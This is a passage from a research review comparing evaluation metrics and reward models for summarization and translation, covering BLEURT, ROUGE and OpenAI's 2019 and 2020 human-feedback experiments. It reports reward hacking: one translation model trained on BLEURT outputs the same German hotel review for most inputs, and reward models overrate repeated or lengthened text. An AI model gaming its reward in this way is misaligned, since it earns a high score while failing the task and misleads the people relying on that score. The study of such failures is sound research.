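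| BERTScore with BERT | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without the synthetic stage | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |
| *Rated translations for training* | *5,360* | *9,492* | *147,691* |

On the 2017 data, BLEURT orders about 81% of pairs the same way the raters do, compared with 66% for BLEU and 79% for BERTScore with RoBERTa. All correlations with the human ratings are lower in 2018 and 2019, when those ratings were noisier.

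BLEURT beats BLEU by a large margin but BERTScore by only a modest one, even though BERTScore uses no human ratings. The official measure for 2019 counts only pairs that raters scored at least 25 points apart on a 100-point scale, and on it BLEURT and BERTScore with RoBERTa are tied at an average of 0.336.

The synthetic stage helps most when ratings are scarce. It added 0.027 to the correlation in 2017 but only 0.006 in 2019, when BLEURT had 27 times as many ratings to train on. A smaller BLEURT gained more in 2017. Its correlation rose from 0.568 to 0.610, higher than that of the large version without synthetic training.

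Sellam and colleagues also tested the signals one at a time. Predicting BERTScore, entailment and back-translation likelihood improved the final metric, while predicting BLEU and ROUGE made it slightly worse. They kept BLEU and ROUGE because overlap might match human ratings better on other tasks.

One such task is WebNLG, where programs write short descriptions of people, places and other entities from database facts. People had rated the output of nine systems for semantics, grammar and fluency, which gave 4,677 rated sentence pairs. BERT trained only on these ratings needed about a third of them to beat BLEU, BERTScore and two other metrics on most of the tests. When it was first trained on synthetic pairs, 836 rated examples were enough to compete with those metrics. Without any WebNLG ratings, a version of BLEURT also trained on translation ratings did about as well as BERTScore.

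### Training on bad translations and testing on good ones

To imitate systems that improve over time, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT mostly on poor translations and tested it mostly on good ones. They sorted the 2017 data by human rating into ten equal groups, from $B=1$ for the worst to $B=10$ for the best. They then kept each translation with probability

$$\frac{1}{B^{\alpha}} \text{ for training}, \qquad \frac{1}{(11-B)^{\alpha}} \text{ for testing}.$$

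At $\alpha = 0$, no examples are removed. At $\alpha = 3$, the training set includes every example from the worst tenth of translations but only one in a thousand from the best tenth, so about 84% of its examples come from the worst tenth. The test set is skewed just as strongly toward the best tenth. Only about 640 training examples remain, so this setting combines a shortage of training data with a change in translation quality between training and test.

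Every metric agreed less with human ratings as the test translations got better. Others had found a similar drop for ROUGE on the best summarizers. Skewed training data hurt BLEURT badly when it was trained without the synthetic stage. It fell below BERTScore at $\alpha = 1$ and below BLEU from $\alpha = 1.5$. With the synthetic stage, it fell below them only at $\alpha = 3$.

The test is weaker evidence of how well BLEURT would work as a reward. All the test translations came from ordinary systems, so the test doesn't show how BLEURT scores the odd texts that a program can produce while maximizing a reward.

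### How far the results carry over to summaries

BLEURT was tested on translation and WebNLG, not on summarization. A translation has to convey the same content as its reference, so comparing the two closely is a good test. But two good summaries of one article can select different facts, so if one is the reference, BLEURT may give the other a lower score even if it recognizes paraphrases well.

BLEURT's input limit is another obstacle. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) reports that the smaller BLEURT model takes at most 128 tokens. An average CNN/DailyMail reference and an average lead-3 summary together exceed that limit.

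Sellam and colleagues did not test BLEURT on ratings of summaries. The closest evidence comes from *MISMATCH*, in which Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) built a similar metric on BERT. They first trained it on about 160,000 synthetic pairs to recognize 13 types of difference between a text and its reference, such as a wrong number or missing information. Then they trained it on human ratings for each of seven tasks. On held-out summaries from SummEval, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.41, averaged over the qualities people judged. The correlation for translations was 0.50.

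For comparison, ROUGE-1 averaged 0.18 on SummEval in Herserant and Guigue's tests. This suggests that a BLEURT-like metric can do better than word overlap once trained on ratings of summaries. The result may not carry over to BLEURT itself, because the metric of Murugesan and colleagues was trained on SummEval ratings and also uses other metrics' scores as inputs.

A direct comparison with a reward model would be even more informative. Stiennon and colleagues could have made one in 2020, but Gehrmann notes that they compared their human preference data with ROUGE rather than the newer metrics based on meaning.

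### BLEURT as a reward for translation

Shu and colleagues took neural translation systems that had trained on imitation and trained them further on BLEURT. For each source sentence, the system proposes ten translations, and BLEURT scores them against the reference. Training then widens the gap between the best and the worst. If $R$ is the BLEURT score, $s$ the system's own score for a translation, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ the translations with the highest and lowest $R$, the loss is

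$$\max\big(0,\ m - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\big), \qquad m = \alpha\,\big(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big).$$

The loss is zero when the system scores the best translation above the worst by at least the margin $m$. Computing it takes the system's scores for only two translations, which saves memory when both the translator and the reward are large networks.

| Into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
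|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

BLEURT rose in all four cases, while BLEU fell in three of them. Shu and colleagues report relative BLEURT gains of 11% to 80%, but percentages mean little for a score that can be negative and has no natural zero. The standard deviation of BLEURT across individual translations is 0.48, so even the gain for Russian is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

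Shu and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare translations for German, Russian and Japanese to find out whether they had improved. Each pair of systems had 50 comparisons per language, and three workers judged each comparison. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the first system in each row, and the rest were ties. Smoothed BLEU, the alternative reward, is a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences.

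| Comparison | Accurate meaning | Fluency | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward against no reward | 24–22 | 21–21 | 23–17 |
| Smoothed BLEU reward against no reward | 26–16 | 21–17 | 22–16 |
| BLEURT reward against smoothed BLEU reward | 27–23 | 23–23 | 25–22 |

Shu and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that training on BLEURT clearly makes translations more complete. With at most 150 comparisons, 23% against 17% is about 34 wins to 26 losses, and a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly a third of the time. The system trained on smoothed BLEU also did at least as well against the original system on all three questions. The workers did not need to know the source language, so they mostly judged translations by the reference, which may favor any reward that uses the reference.

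The experiment shows that BLEURT can serve as a reward without ruining the translations. For Japanese, BLEU fell by 8 points, but workers found the new translations about as accurate and complete as the old ones. Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. However, they noticed that BLEURT was erratic with rare words. For example, replacing one wrong surname with another could change the score considerably.

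### One hotel review for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in six translation directions, using a newer version of BLEURT that covers several languages. They got much worse results in some directions. Their method, minimum risk training, generates 12 translations of each sentence and shifts probability toward the ones with higher scores.

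They also tracked other metrics to detect damage, including COMET, a learned metric that takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference. The table shows how these metrics had changed when BLEURT was highest. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Direction | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15% | −435% | −100% | 5,750 |
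| English to Chinese | +29% | −349% | −97% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2% | −8% | −51% | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | +3% | −1% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +2% | +12% | −7% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | +1% | −4% | 250 |

The English-to-German system had mostly stopped translating. Its most frequent output was a clumsy German hotel review that praises the location and the helpful staff twice. It gave this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a copy that differs by one capital letter for another 386. BLEURT scored the review at 0.87 against the reference "123" and at 0.90 against "a".

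ROUGE doesn't have this weakness. The hotel review shares no words with "123", and no single text can overlap heavily with thousands of different references. BLEURT's score is a learned function of both texts, and nothing guarantees that it depends on the reference for every candidate. The original synthetic pairs may contribute, because each candidate is an altered version of its reference, so BLEURT is trained on little fluent text that is unrelated to the reference.

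Yan and colleagues trace the hotel theme to the translation data, which contain many hotel reviews, so the system could easily produce one. They suspect that BLEURT does not penalize such reviews enough because its own training included similar data, but they did not retrain it to test this.

BLEURT remained stable in all three directions into English, which agrees with the results of Shu and colleagues. It also peaked within 550 steps in these runs and hardly rose. English summaries are closer to these cases than to the German one, but none of these experiments trained a summarizer, so it is unclear whether BLEURT would be a safe reward for one. Gehrmann's survey describes metrics based on meaning as much less prone to reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task) than word-overlap metrics, but the hotel reviews are a clear exception.

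Two changes prevented the collapse in English-to-German translation. The first was to mix in the imitation loss, as Paulus and colleagues had done with ROUGE. Results were best when the BLEURT-based loss had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 and the imitation loss had the rest. The second was to combine BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, so that a text had to score well on both metrics. The outputs were then as varied as the reference translations. However, Yan and colleagues had no human ratings of these systems, so their results would not reveal a weakness shared by all their metrics.

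### Scoring against the source instead

Datasets other than CNN/DailyMail also contain poor references. *SEAHORSE* (2023) is a dataset of 96,645 summaries in six languages, each with human answers to six yes-or-no questions. One question, on attribution, is whether the article supports everything in the summary. Raters judged the human-written references in the same way as the other summaries, without comparing the two. They answered yes on attribution for only 54% of the references, compared with 69% of summaries by a version of Google's PaLM language model trained for the task. When a reference contains unsupported details, a reference-based metric can reward a summarizer for reproducing them.

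Reference-free metrics avoid this problem. SUPERT (Gao, Zhao and Eger) selects important sentences from the source documents and uses them as a substitute reference, with no training on human ratings. CometKiwi, a translation metric, is trained on human ratings and takes only the source sentence and its translation as input.

Gehrmann tested CometKiwi on a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the hard pairs, whose human ratings were close.

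| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi, 550 million parameters | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Gehrmann emphasizes the translations out of English, where CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, has the best average. It does much worse on translations into English, trailing GPT-4o by 18 points on Chinese. It averages 68% over all four directions, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. These results support testing specialized metrics alongside large language models, but not replacing the models with CometKiwi. Gehrmann also reports that reference-free metrics have improved a lot but still perform worse than reference-based ones.

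A common objection to reference-free metrics is that they give higher scores to texts like those their own underlying model would write. If a metric $r(x,y)$ needs only the source $x$ and the candidate $y$, a program can search for the output $y^*$ that scores highest for each source. The metric is thus also a summarizer or translator, and when it is used to evaluate other systems, even a human text that is better than $y^*$ cannot score higher.

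This argument shows that a bias is possible, but not how large it is. A metric trained on good ratings might give high scores to the outputs that people prefer. The risk is greater when the score is the probability that a language model assigns to a text. Yan and colleagues tried such a score, BARTScore, as a reward. For translations out of English, they used a version that needs no reference, and BLEU fell to zero in all three directions. They suggest that such scores are higher for sentences that a model can easily generate.

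### Trained metrics and prompted language models

SEAHORSE also allows a comparison between a trained reference-free metric and general language models. The dataset's creators at Google trained a separate version of mT5, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters, for each of the six questions. Each version takes an article and a summary and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no.

Gehrmann gave several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the human raters' instructions and asked them to judge attribution in 7,793 test summaries of news articles. The trained metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the raters' answers, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for the prompted models.

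The trained metric had the advantage of learning from the same group of raters, so it could learn their habits as well as the meaning of attribution. The raters agreed with each other on attribution only 73% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. If individual ratings are that reliable, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.47} = 0.69$ with them. The prompted models matched a rater's answer in 70% to 74% of cases, about as often as another rater would. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, which suggests they apply a similar standard that differs somewhat from the raters'.

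Gehrmann concludes that it is unclear whether prompted models have caught up with trained metrics on attribution, and newer models may do better than those he tested in 2025. However, results on *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark with 95 tests on summarization, creative writing and other tasks, also favor training. Simple linear models trained on the internal states of the language model Qwen3-32B picked the text people preferred in 78.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or prompted GPT-5.4 judge. But the linear models came first in only 43 of the 95 tests, and a better prompt for GPT-5.4 narrowed the gap on some tasks.

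## Which measure predicts readers' choices: the OpenAI comparison of 2020

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how often ROUGE, two reward models and some simpler measures picked the same summary as a labeler. The larger reward model agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with each other. ROUGE did about as well as counting words, and on summaries by the best model it did no better than chance. These results are useful only if the labelers' choices are worth predicting, and those choices were the weak point of an earlier OpenAI experiment by Ziegler and colleagues.

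### Labelers who preferred copied text

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers from Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices and used its score to train the summarizer. During this training, labelers kept judging new samples from the summarizer, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

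For comparison, the researchers trained one model only on reference summaries and another first on reference summaries and then on the reward model. In the table, "ROUGE" is the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. "Preferred" is the share of 1,024 documents for which at least two of three labelers chose that row's summary over one from the model trained only on the reward model. "Accurate" is the number of summaries, out of 30, in which the researchers found no unsupported statement.

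| Summarizer | Reddit: ROUGE | Preferred | Accurate | News: ROUGE | Preferred | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 11.2 | – | 26 | 28.7 | – | 29 |
| References, then reward model | 12.5 | 20% | 11 | 31.6 | 26% | 20 |
| References only | 11.9 | 3% | 8 | 31.1 | 20% | 19 |
| GPT-2 without further training | 10.6 | 4% | 6 | 20.6 | 9% | 6 |
| Lead-3 | 11.8 | 55% | – | 31.6 | 60% | – |
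| Reference summaries | – | 4% | – | – | 16% | – |

On both datasets, the model trained on references and then on the reward model had the highest ROUGE score, but labelers preferred summaries from the model trained only on the reward model, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news.

The model that labelers liked had learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the model that had started from reference summaries. It copied selectively, beginning 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post but almost never doing so when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The reward model may not have taught it to skip greetings, because GPT-2 did so without further training.

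Labelers had one good reason to favor copying, since copied sentences are usually true. Their instructions penalized invented information but not copying. The models that paraphrased often did it badly, swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. But accuracy can hardly explain why labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts, since each post's own author had written the reference. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this is quick to do. Labels went straight into training, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeler's choices by the time the researchers identified that person.

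Random variation between training runs also makes the preferences hard to interpret. On Reddit, the model trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 in 60% of cases. The size of the benefit from collecting labels during training is uncertain too. The paper's introduction gives a 71% preference for this method on Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.

The researchers also labeled some of the Reddit comparisons themselves. They agreed with each other on the best of four summaries 61% of the time, but with the labelers only 38% of the time; guessing would give 25%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labelers, but its table lists that figure for agreement between two labelers.) The labelers' preferences are therefore weak evidence against ROUGE. A summary with a lower ROUGE score can win with these labelers simply because it copies from the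 source text.

### How the labeling changed

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 experiment, collected choices in large batches and retrained their models between batches, which gave them time to check the labels. They also worked closely with the labelers, whom they hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the companies Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training that showed them which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and dismiss the weakest. OpenAI paid by the hour, which gave labelers less reason to rush.

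Labelers also compared two summaries at a time, instead of four. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposes ambiguities that a reader who knows the post might miss. They then rated their preference on a nine-point scale, from definitely preferring one summary to definitely preferring the other. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching the post's style.

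The raw agreement rates of the two experiments aren't comparable, because guessing is right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. The values in brackets correct for this using $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is the agreement rate and $c$ is the rate from guessing, so 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The 2020 figures are for pairs of summaries by a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters.

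| Judges | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two labelers | 46% (0.28) | 69% (0.37) |

Agreement between researchers hardly changed, so the task was probably about as hard as before. Agreement between researchers and labelers tripled after correction. It looks higher than agreement between researchers, but the two may be equal given the margins of error (4 points for researchers, 2 for researchers and labelers). Across all the comparisons used to train the reward model, researchers and labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

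OpenAI trained the labelers to apply the researchers' standard and let go of those who didn't, so high agreement shows that the labelers had learned this standard, not that other readers share it. Unlike the labelers in 2019, the new ones did not reward copying for its own sake. In 2019, labelers preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to its author's summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 such extracts did poorly on Reddit. Part of this change may come from the references, since Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short ones from the dataset.

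The finished dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, all of Reddit summaries. In about 28,000, one of the two summaries is the reference. Another 18,000 compare two samples from the same supervised model, and about 8,700 compare two samples from the same model after training on an earlier reward model.

### Two summaries from the same model

A metric can agree with labelers without measuring the quality of individual summaries. Suppose labelers prefer model A's summaries to model B's 70% of the time. A metric that detects A's style and always scores A's summary higher would agree with them 70% of the time, but it would be useless for choosing between two summaries by A.

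Stiennon and colleagues excluded this possibility by testing only on pairs of summaries that the same model had written at the same temperature. Temperature controls how random the writing is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next word, and at 1 it draws words according to their predicted probabilities. The summaries of Reddit posts used a temperature of 0.7. The design also matches training, where the reward has to distinguish better from worse samples of a single policy. In SummEval, by contrast, the competing summaries of an article come from different systems.

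The simpler measures were length, copying and log probability. Copying is the number of word pairs in the longest series that appears in the same order in both summary and post, divided by the total number in the summary. Log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a supervised model assigns to the summary. The table shows the percentage of the time each measure picked the summary that a labeler preferred. The first three columns are for Reddit posts and the last is for news.

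| Measure | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B human feedback | News, 6.7B supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (longer is better) | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 62.4 |
| Copying (more is better) | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 49.6 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| Log probability, 6.7B model | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 65.8 | 67.5 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
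| Another labeler | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 66.9 |

The larger reward model uses no reference summary, yet on samples from the 1.3B model it predicts labelers' choices 13 points more accurately than ROUGE does. The standard errors are 1.3 points for ROUGE and 1.8 for the reward model. On these samples, ROUGE does no better than the copying measure, which also needs no reference and picks the summary that takes more of its wording from the post.

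Matching another labeler sounds like the best possible result, but it isn't. Individual labelers make mistakes and have their own tastes, and a model trained on thousands of choices can average these out. How much better a predictor could do depends on how often labelers agree. Suppose that a share $q$ of labelers prefers the more popular summary in a pair. Two of them then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a perfect predictor of the popular choice agrees with any one of them with probability $q$. If two labelers agree at an average rate $a$ over all pairs, the perfect predictor's average rate is at most

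$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

For the 1.3B samples, where $a = 0.686$, the limit is 80.5%. The majority vote of at least three labelers predicted another labeler's choice 74.4% of the time. The reward model's accuracy of 70.8% is close to that of a single labeler but below that of a small panel.

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

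### Why agreement falls as summaries improve

Every measure matches labelers' choices less often on samples from the human-feedback model than on samples from the supervised model of the same size. The main reason is probably that the human-feedback model's summaries of a post are closer in quality. Labelers agreed with each other only 60.4% of the time on these pairs, compared with 70.8% for the supervised model, although the lower figure has a standard error of 5.9 points.

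A modest change in quality can produce such a drop. Under the reward models' preference formula, labelers pick the better summary 80% of the time if it scores 1.4 points higher, so two labelers agree on 68% of pairs. If the difference shrinks to 1 point, they pick the better summary 73% of the time and agree on 61% of pairs.

A separate analysis of OpenAI's published data supports this explanation. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, asked the language model GPT-4 to choose between the two summaries in 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons and sorted the results by how sure the labelers had been:

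| Labeler's judgment | Pairs | GPT-4 agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly better | 1,273 | 61.0% |
| Likely better | 1,227 | 72.6% |
| Very likely better | 964 | 74.7% |
| Definitely better | 1,536 | 81.5% |

GPT-4 is a different kind of judge from OpenAI's reward models, but like them, it agrees with labelers less often when the choice is close.

The reward model was also at a disadvantage on the human-feedback samples, because the policy that wrote them had been trained to earn high scores from it. That training rewards even summaries that the model overrates, so its errors should be more common among these samples than elsewhere. It still agreed with labelers 62.3% of the time, almost six standard errors above chance.

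ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell from 56.9% to 49.9%, and closer pairs alone may not explain the whole drop. The reward model's lead over chance shrank from 19.7 points to 12.3, so it kept about 60% of its lead. If ROUGE had kept the same share, it would have agreed with labelers about 54% of the time. Its actual 49.9% is about two standard errors lower, which suggests that ROUGE lost a larger share of its lead than the reward model did, but doesn't prove it.

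A larger loss for ROUGE is plausible because overlap with the reference can expose a summary that misses the point of the post, and weaker models write such summaries more often. Once both summaries cover the main point, they differ in emphasis, accuracy and wording, and the reference is just one person's version of these. Labelers also preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the references in most cases, even after a correction for length, so being closer to the reference is no longer a good sign that a summary is better.

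Hu and colleagues also studied which features were associated with a summary being preferred. They had GPT-4 label features such as clarity or invented facts, and computed others, such as length. They then ranked the features by counting each feature of the preferred summary as a win over each feature of the other. On Reddit posts, serving the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice, ranked highest, followed by clarity, matching the post's style and fluency. Containing many invented facts ranked lowest. ROUGE measures none of these directly. The ranking is rough, because a preferred summary's irrelevant features get credit along with the ones that mattered, and GPT-4 made errors in more than a tenth of the labels the researchers checked. But it fits the instructions OpenAI gave its labelers.

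Log probability did worst on these samples, matching labelers' choices 47.3% of the time. It favors short summaries because every additional word lowers the probability of the whole text. On the human-feedback samples, it picked the longer summary only 30% of the time, while labelers picked it 56% of the time. A supervised model's probabilities also reflect how that model would write, and the human-feedback policy had moved away from that style toward what labelers preferred.

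### From Reddit posts to news

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models only on summaries of Reddit posts, but also tested them on news summaries by a 6.7B model trained on CNN/DailyMail references. The larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). This result is better than that of Böhm and colleagues' 2019 reward when it was applied to summaries of several articles instead of one, though that was a different change of task.

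Length alone predicted labelers' choices between news summaries 62.4% of the time, four points below the reward model and seven above ROUGE. The paper's main text gives 62.4% for the smaller reward model, but the appendix gives 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length. Hu and colleagues likewise found that labelers cared more about length in news summaries than in Reddit ones.

A shared taste for longer summaries does not account for the reward model's success, however. It chose the longer news summary 64.7% of the time, and labelers did so 62.4% of the time. If their choices had nothing else in common, they would agree on

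$$0.647 \times 0.624 + 0.353 \times 0.376 = 0.54,$$

or 54% of pairs. The reward model must therefore have picked up other things that labelers value in news summaries too.

One result on news is more favorable to ROUGE. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the measures with the majority choice of several labelers, ROUGE agreed 75.0% of the time and the larger reward model 80.0%. The standard errors are above 6 points, which implies only about 40 comparisons. On the human-feedback samples, ROUGE agreed with the majority 35.0% of the time, with a standard error of 10.5 points. These figures are too uncertain to change the overall conclusion, but they don't rule out that ROUGE predicts the majority choice on news better than it predicts one person's.

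### What the reward models notice and miss

Stiennon and colleagues also constructed pairs in which one summary should be better than the other. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the summary in the first column. Its figures come from the paper's appendix and differ from those in the main text by up to about three percentage points. For reversed roles, for example, the larger reward model's figure is 97.4% in the appendix and 97.2% in the main text.

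| Intended to be better | Intended to be worse | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with the people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Post's first three sentences | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences in order | Same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Post's title | Same title, repeated | 84.6% | 58.4% |
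| Reference summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The reward models do well where ROUGE is weakest. Swapping two names or shuffling sentences doesn't change ROUGE-1, and shuffling affects ROUGE-2 only through the word pairs that span two sentences.

ROUGE would handle repeated titles better than the larger reward model, which preferred the doubled title 41.6% of the time. Suppose a title has 12 words, 6 of which match a 30-word reference. Its ROUGE-1 is $2 \times 6/(12+30) = 0.29$. Repeating the title normally adds words without adding matches, so the score drops to $12/54 = 0.22$. The smaller reward model made this mistake much less often than the larger one, so a model that predicts labelers' choices better overall can still be worse on a particular kind of bad summary. Labelers would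 rarely have seen a repeated title, so the training data contained few examples from which the reward model could learn that repetition is bad.

The 1.3B model learned from the data to favor summaries containing the question "What should I do?" About two thirds of the posts in the dataset are about relationships, and many of these end in a request for advice. The test used posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the question was pointless there. The 1.3B model still preferred the summary with the question in about two thirds of cases. The 6.7B model mostly avoided this error.

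In another test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and different labelers then compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. The table shows how often each judge preferred the edited version.

| Effect of the edit on length | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

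The larger reward model comes close to the labelers overall but is biased toward longer summaries. It matches them when an improving edit lengthens the summary and is 10 points behind when the edit shortens it. The overall figure understates the effect of this bias because only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. With equal numbers of lengthening and shortening edits, the reward model would score the edited summary higher 78% of the time, while labelers would prefer it 82% of the time.

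The reward model reacts to small changes in meaning, even edits to a single word or phrase, but not always in the right direction. In one summary, a friend smashes the writer's phone, and the edit corrected "I lost a good friend" to "I lost a good phone". The score fell by 0.64, so the model gave the corrected version only a 35% chance of being preferred. In another, changing "pining after a guy" to "pining after my ex" raised the score by 0.69, equivalent to a 67% chance.

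A metric that occasionally makes such errors can still predict most choices. The errors matter more when researchers train a summarizer on the score or use it to pick the highest-scoring of many samples, as Stiennon and colleagues did in a separate best-of-N test.

### What the comparison left out

Gehrmann objects that Stiennon and colleagues left out metrics based on meaning, widely accepted measures of agreement, and existing collections of human preferences. He also complains more broadly that research on reward models developed separately from research on evaluation metrics, and he sees this experiment as an example.

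The choice of agreement measure matters least, because converting the agreement rates into Kendall correlations (assuming no ties) still leaves the larger reward model ahead of ROUGE. On the 1.3B samples, the correlations are 0.42 for the reward model and 0.15 for ROUGE. On the human-feedback samples, they are 0.25 and 0.00.

The lack of outside ratings is a more serious gap. The reward model was trained on choices made by the same group of labelers whose choices it had to predict, so it could learn their habits, including any that OpenAI's training had given them, while ROUGE could not, because it isn't trained on human choices. The news test used the same kind of judge on a different kind of text. The reward model also agreed with the researchers 78.0% of the time on the 1.3B samples, but those researchers had taught the labelers their standard. Ratings by other people, such as those Chaganty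 and colleagues published in 2018, would have shown how much of the reward model's lead depends on OpenAI's particular idea of a good summary.

The experiment also left out metrics based on meaning, so it shows that a reward model predicts these labelers better than ROUGE does, but not that the reward model beats every automatic metric of its time. BERTScore or BLEURT might have done better than ROUGE, since both can recognize a paraphrase. Their results would not change ROUGE's 49.9% on the best model's summaries.

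Adding BERTScore to the comparison would also have helped explain that figure. If BERTScore had stayed well above chance on the same pairs, the main cause would be that ROUGE matches words instead of meanings. If BERTScore had also fallen to 50%, the more likely cause would be the reference summaries, which would affect any metric that relies on them.

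## Which measure is better to optimize: the OpenAI experiment of 2020

A measure that agrees with people on ordinary pairs of summaries may still select a poor summary from hundreds, because errors that rarely matter in a random pair can determine which summary scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection, using ROUGE and three reward models. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less than selecting by any of the reward models, and the benefit peaked at a smaller N. A reward model can fail in the same way, and one failed badly when the researchers trained a summarizer on it with too weak a penalty.

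### Selecting from up to 2,048 summaries

A single supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters generated all the candidate summaries, up to 2,048 per post, at a temperature of 0.7. Labelers compared the reference summary with the candidate that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. Two of the reward models were the final versions, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The third was an earlier 1.3B version trained on about three quarters as many comparisons.

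Best-of-N takes a lot of computation, but it allows a clean comparison. It uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 while a reward model's scores have no fixed limits. In reinforcement learning, the scale would matter, because training subtracts a KL penalty from the score. Best-of-N also leaves the summarizer unchanged, so any difference between the selected summaries comes from the measure used to select them.

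ROUGE did worst, even though it had the advantage of comparing every candidate with the reference, which the reward models were not given. As N grew, labelers' preference for the ROUGE-selected summaries peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than for those selected by any reward model, and then fell much faster. Stiennon and colleagues present these results in a graph without a table of percentages and word them cautiously (ROUGE "appears to peak"), so the order of the curves is more certain than the exact position of each peak.

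The two final reward models had their own advantage, because about 4,200 of their training comparisons include a summary that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of 8 to 512 samples from this same supervised model. Labelers had therefore already corrected some of the mistakes that best-of-N brings out. However, the earlier 1.3B reward model also beat ROUGE, and it had no training data from this supervised model.

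### How far best-of-N moves the output

The KL divergence from the supervised model measures how much best-of-N changes the summaries readers see. Suppose a share $u$ of the model's output scores below a given summary. If that summary is sampled, best-of-N selects it when the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ samples can be the one selected, so best-of-N multiplies the summary's original probability by $N u^{N-1}$. With $N = 64$, the highest-scoring summary becomes 64 times as likely, one at the 95th percentile about 2.5 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile one-twelfth as likely.

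The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

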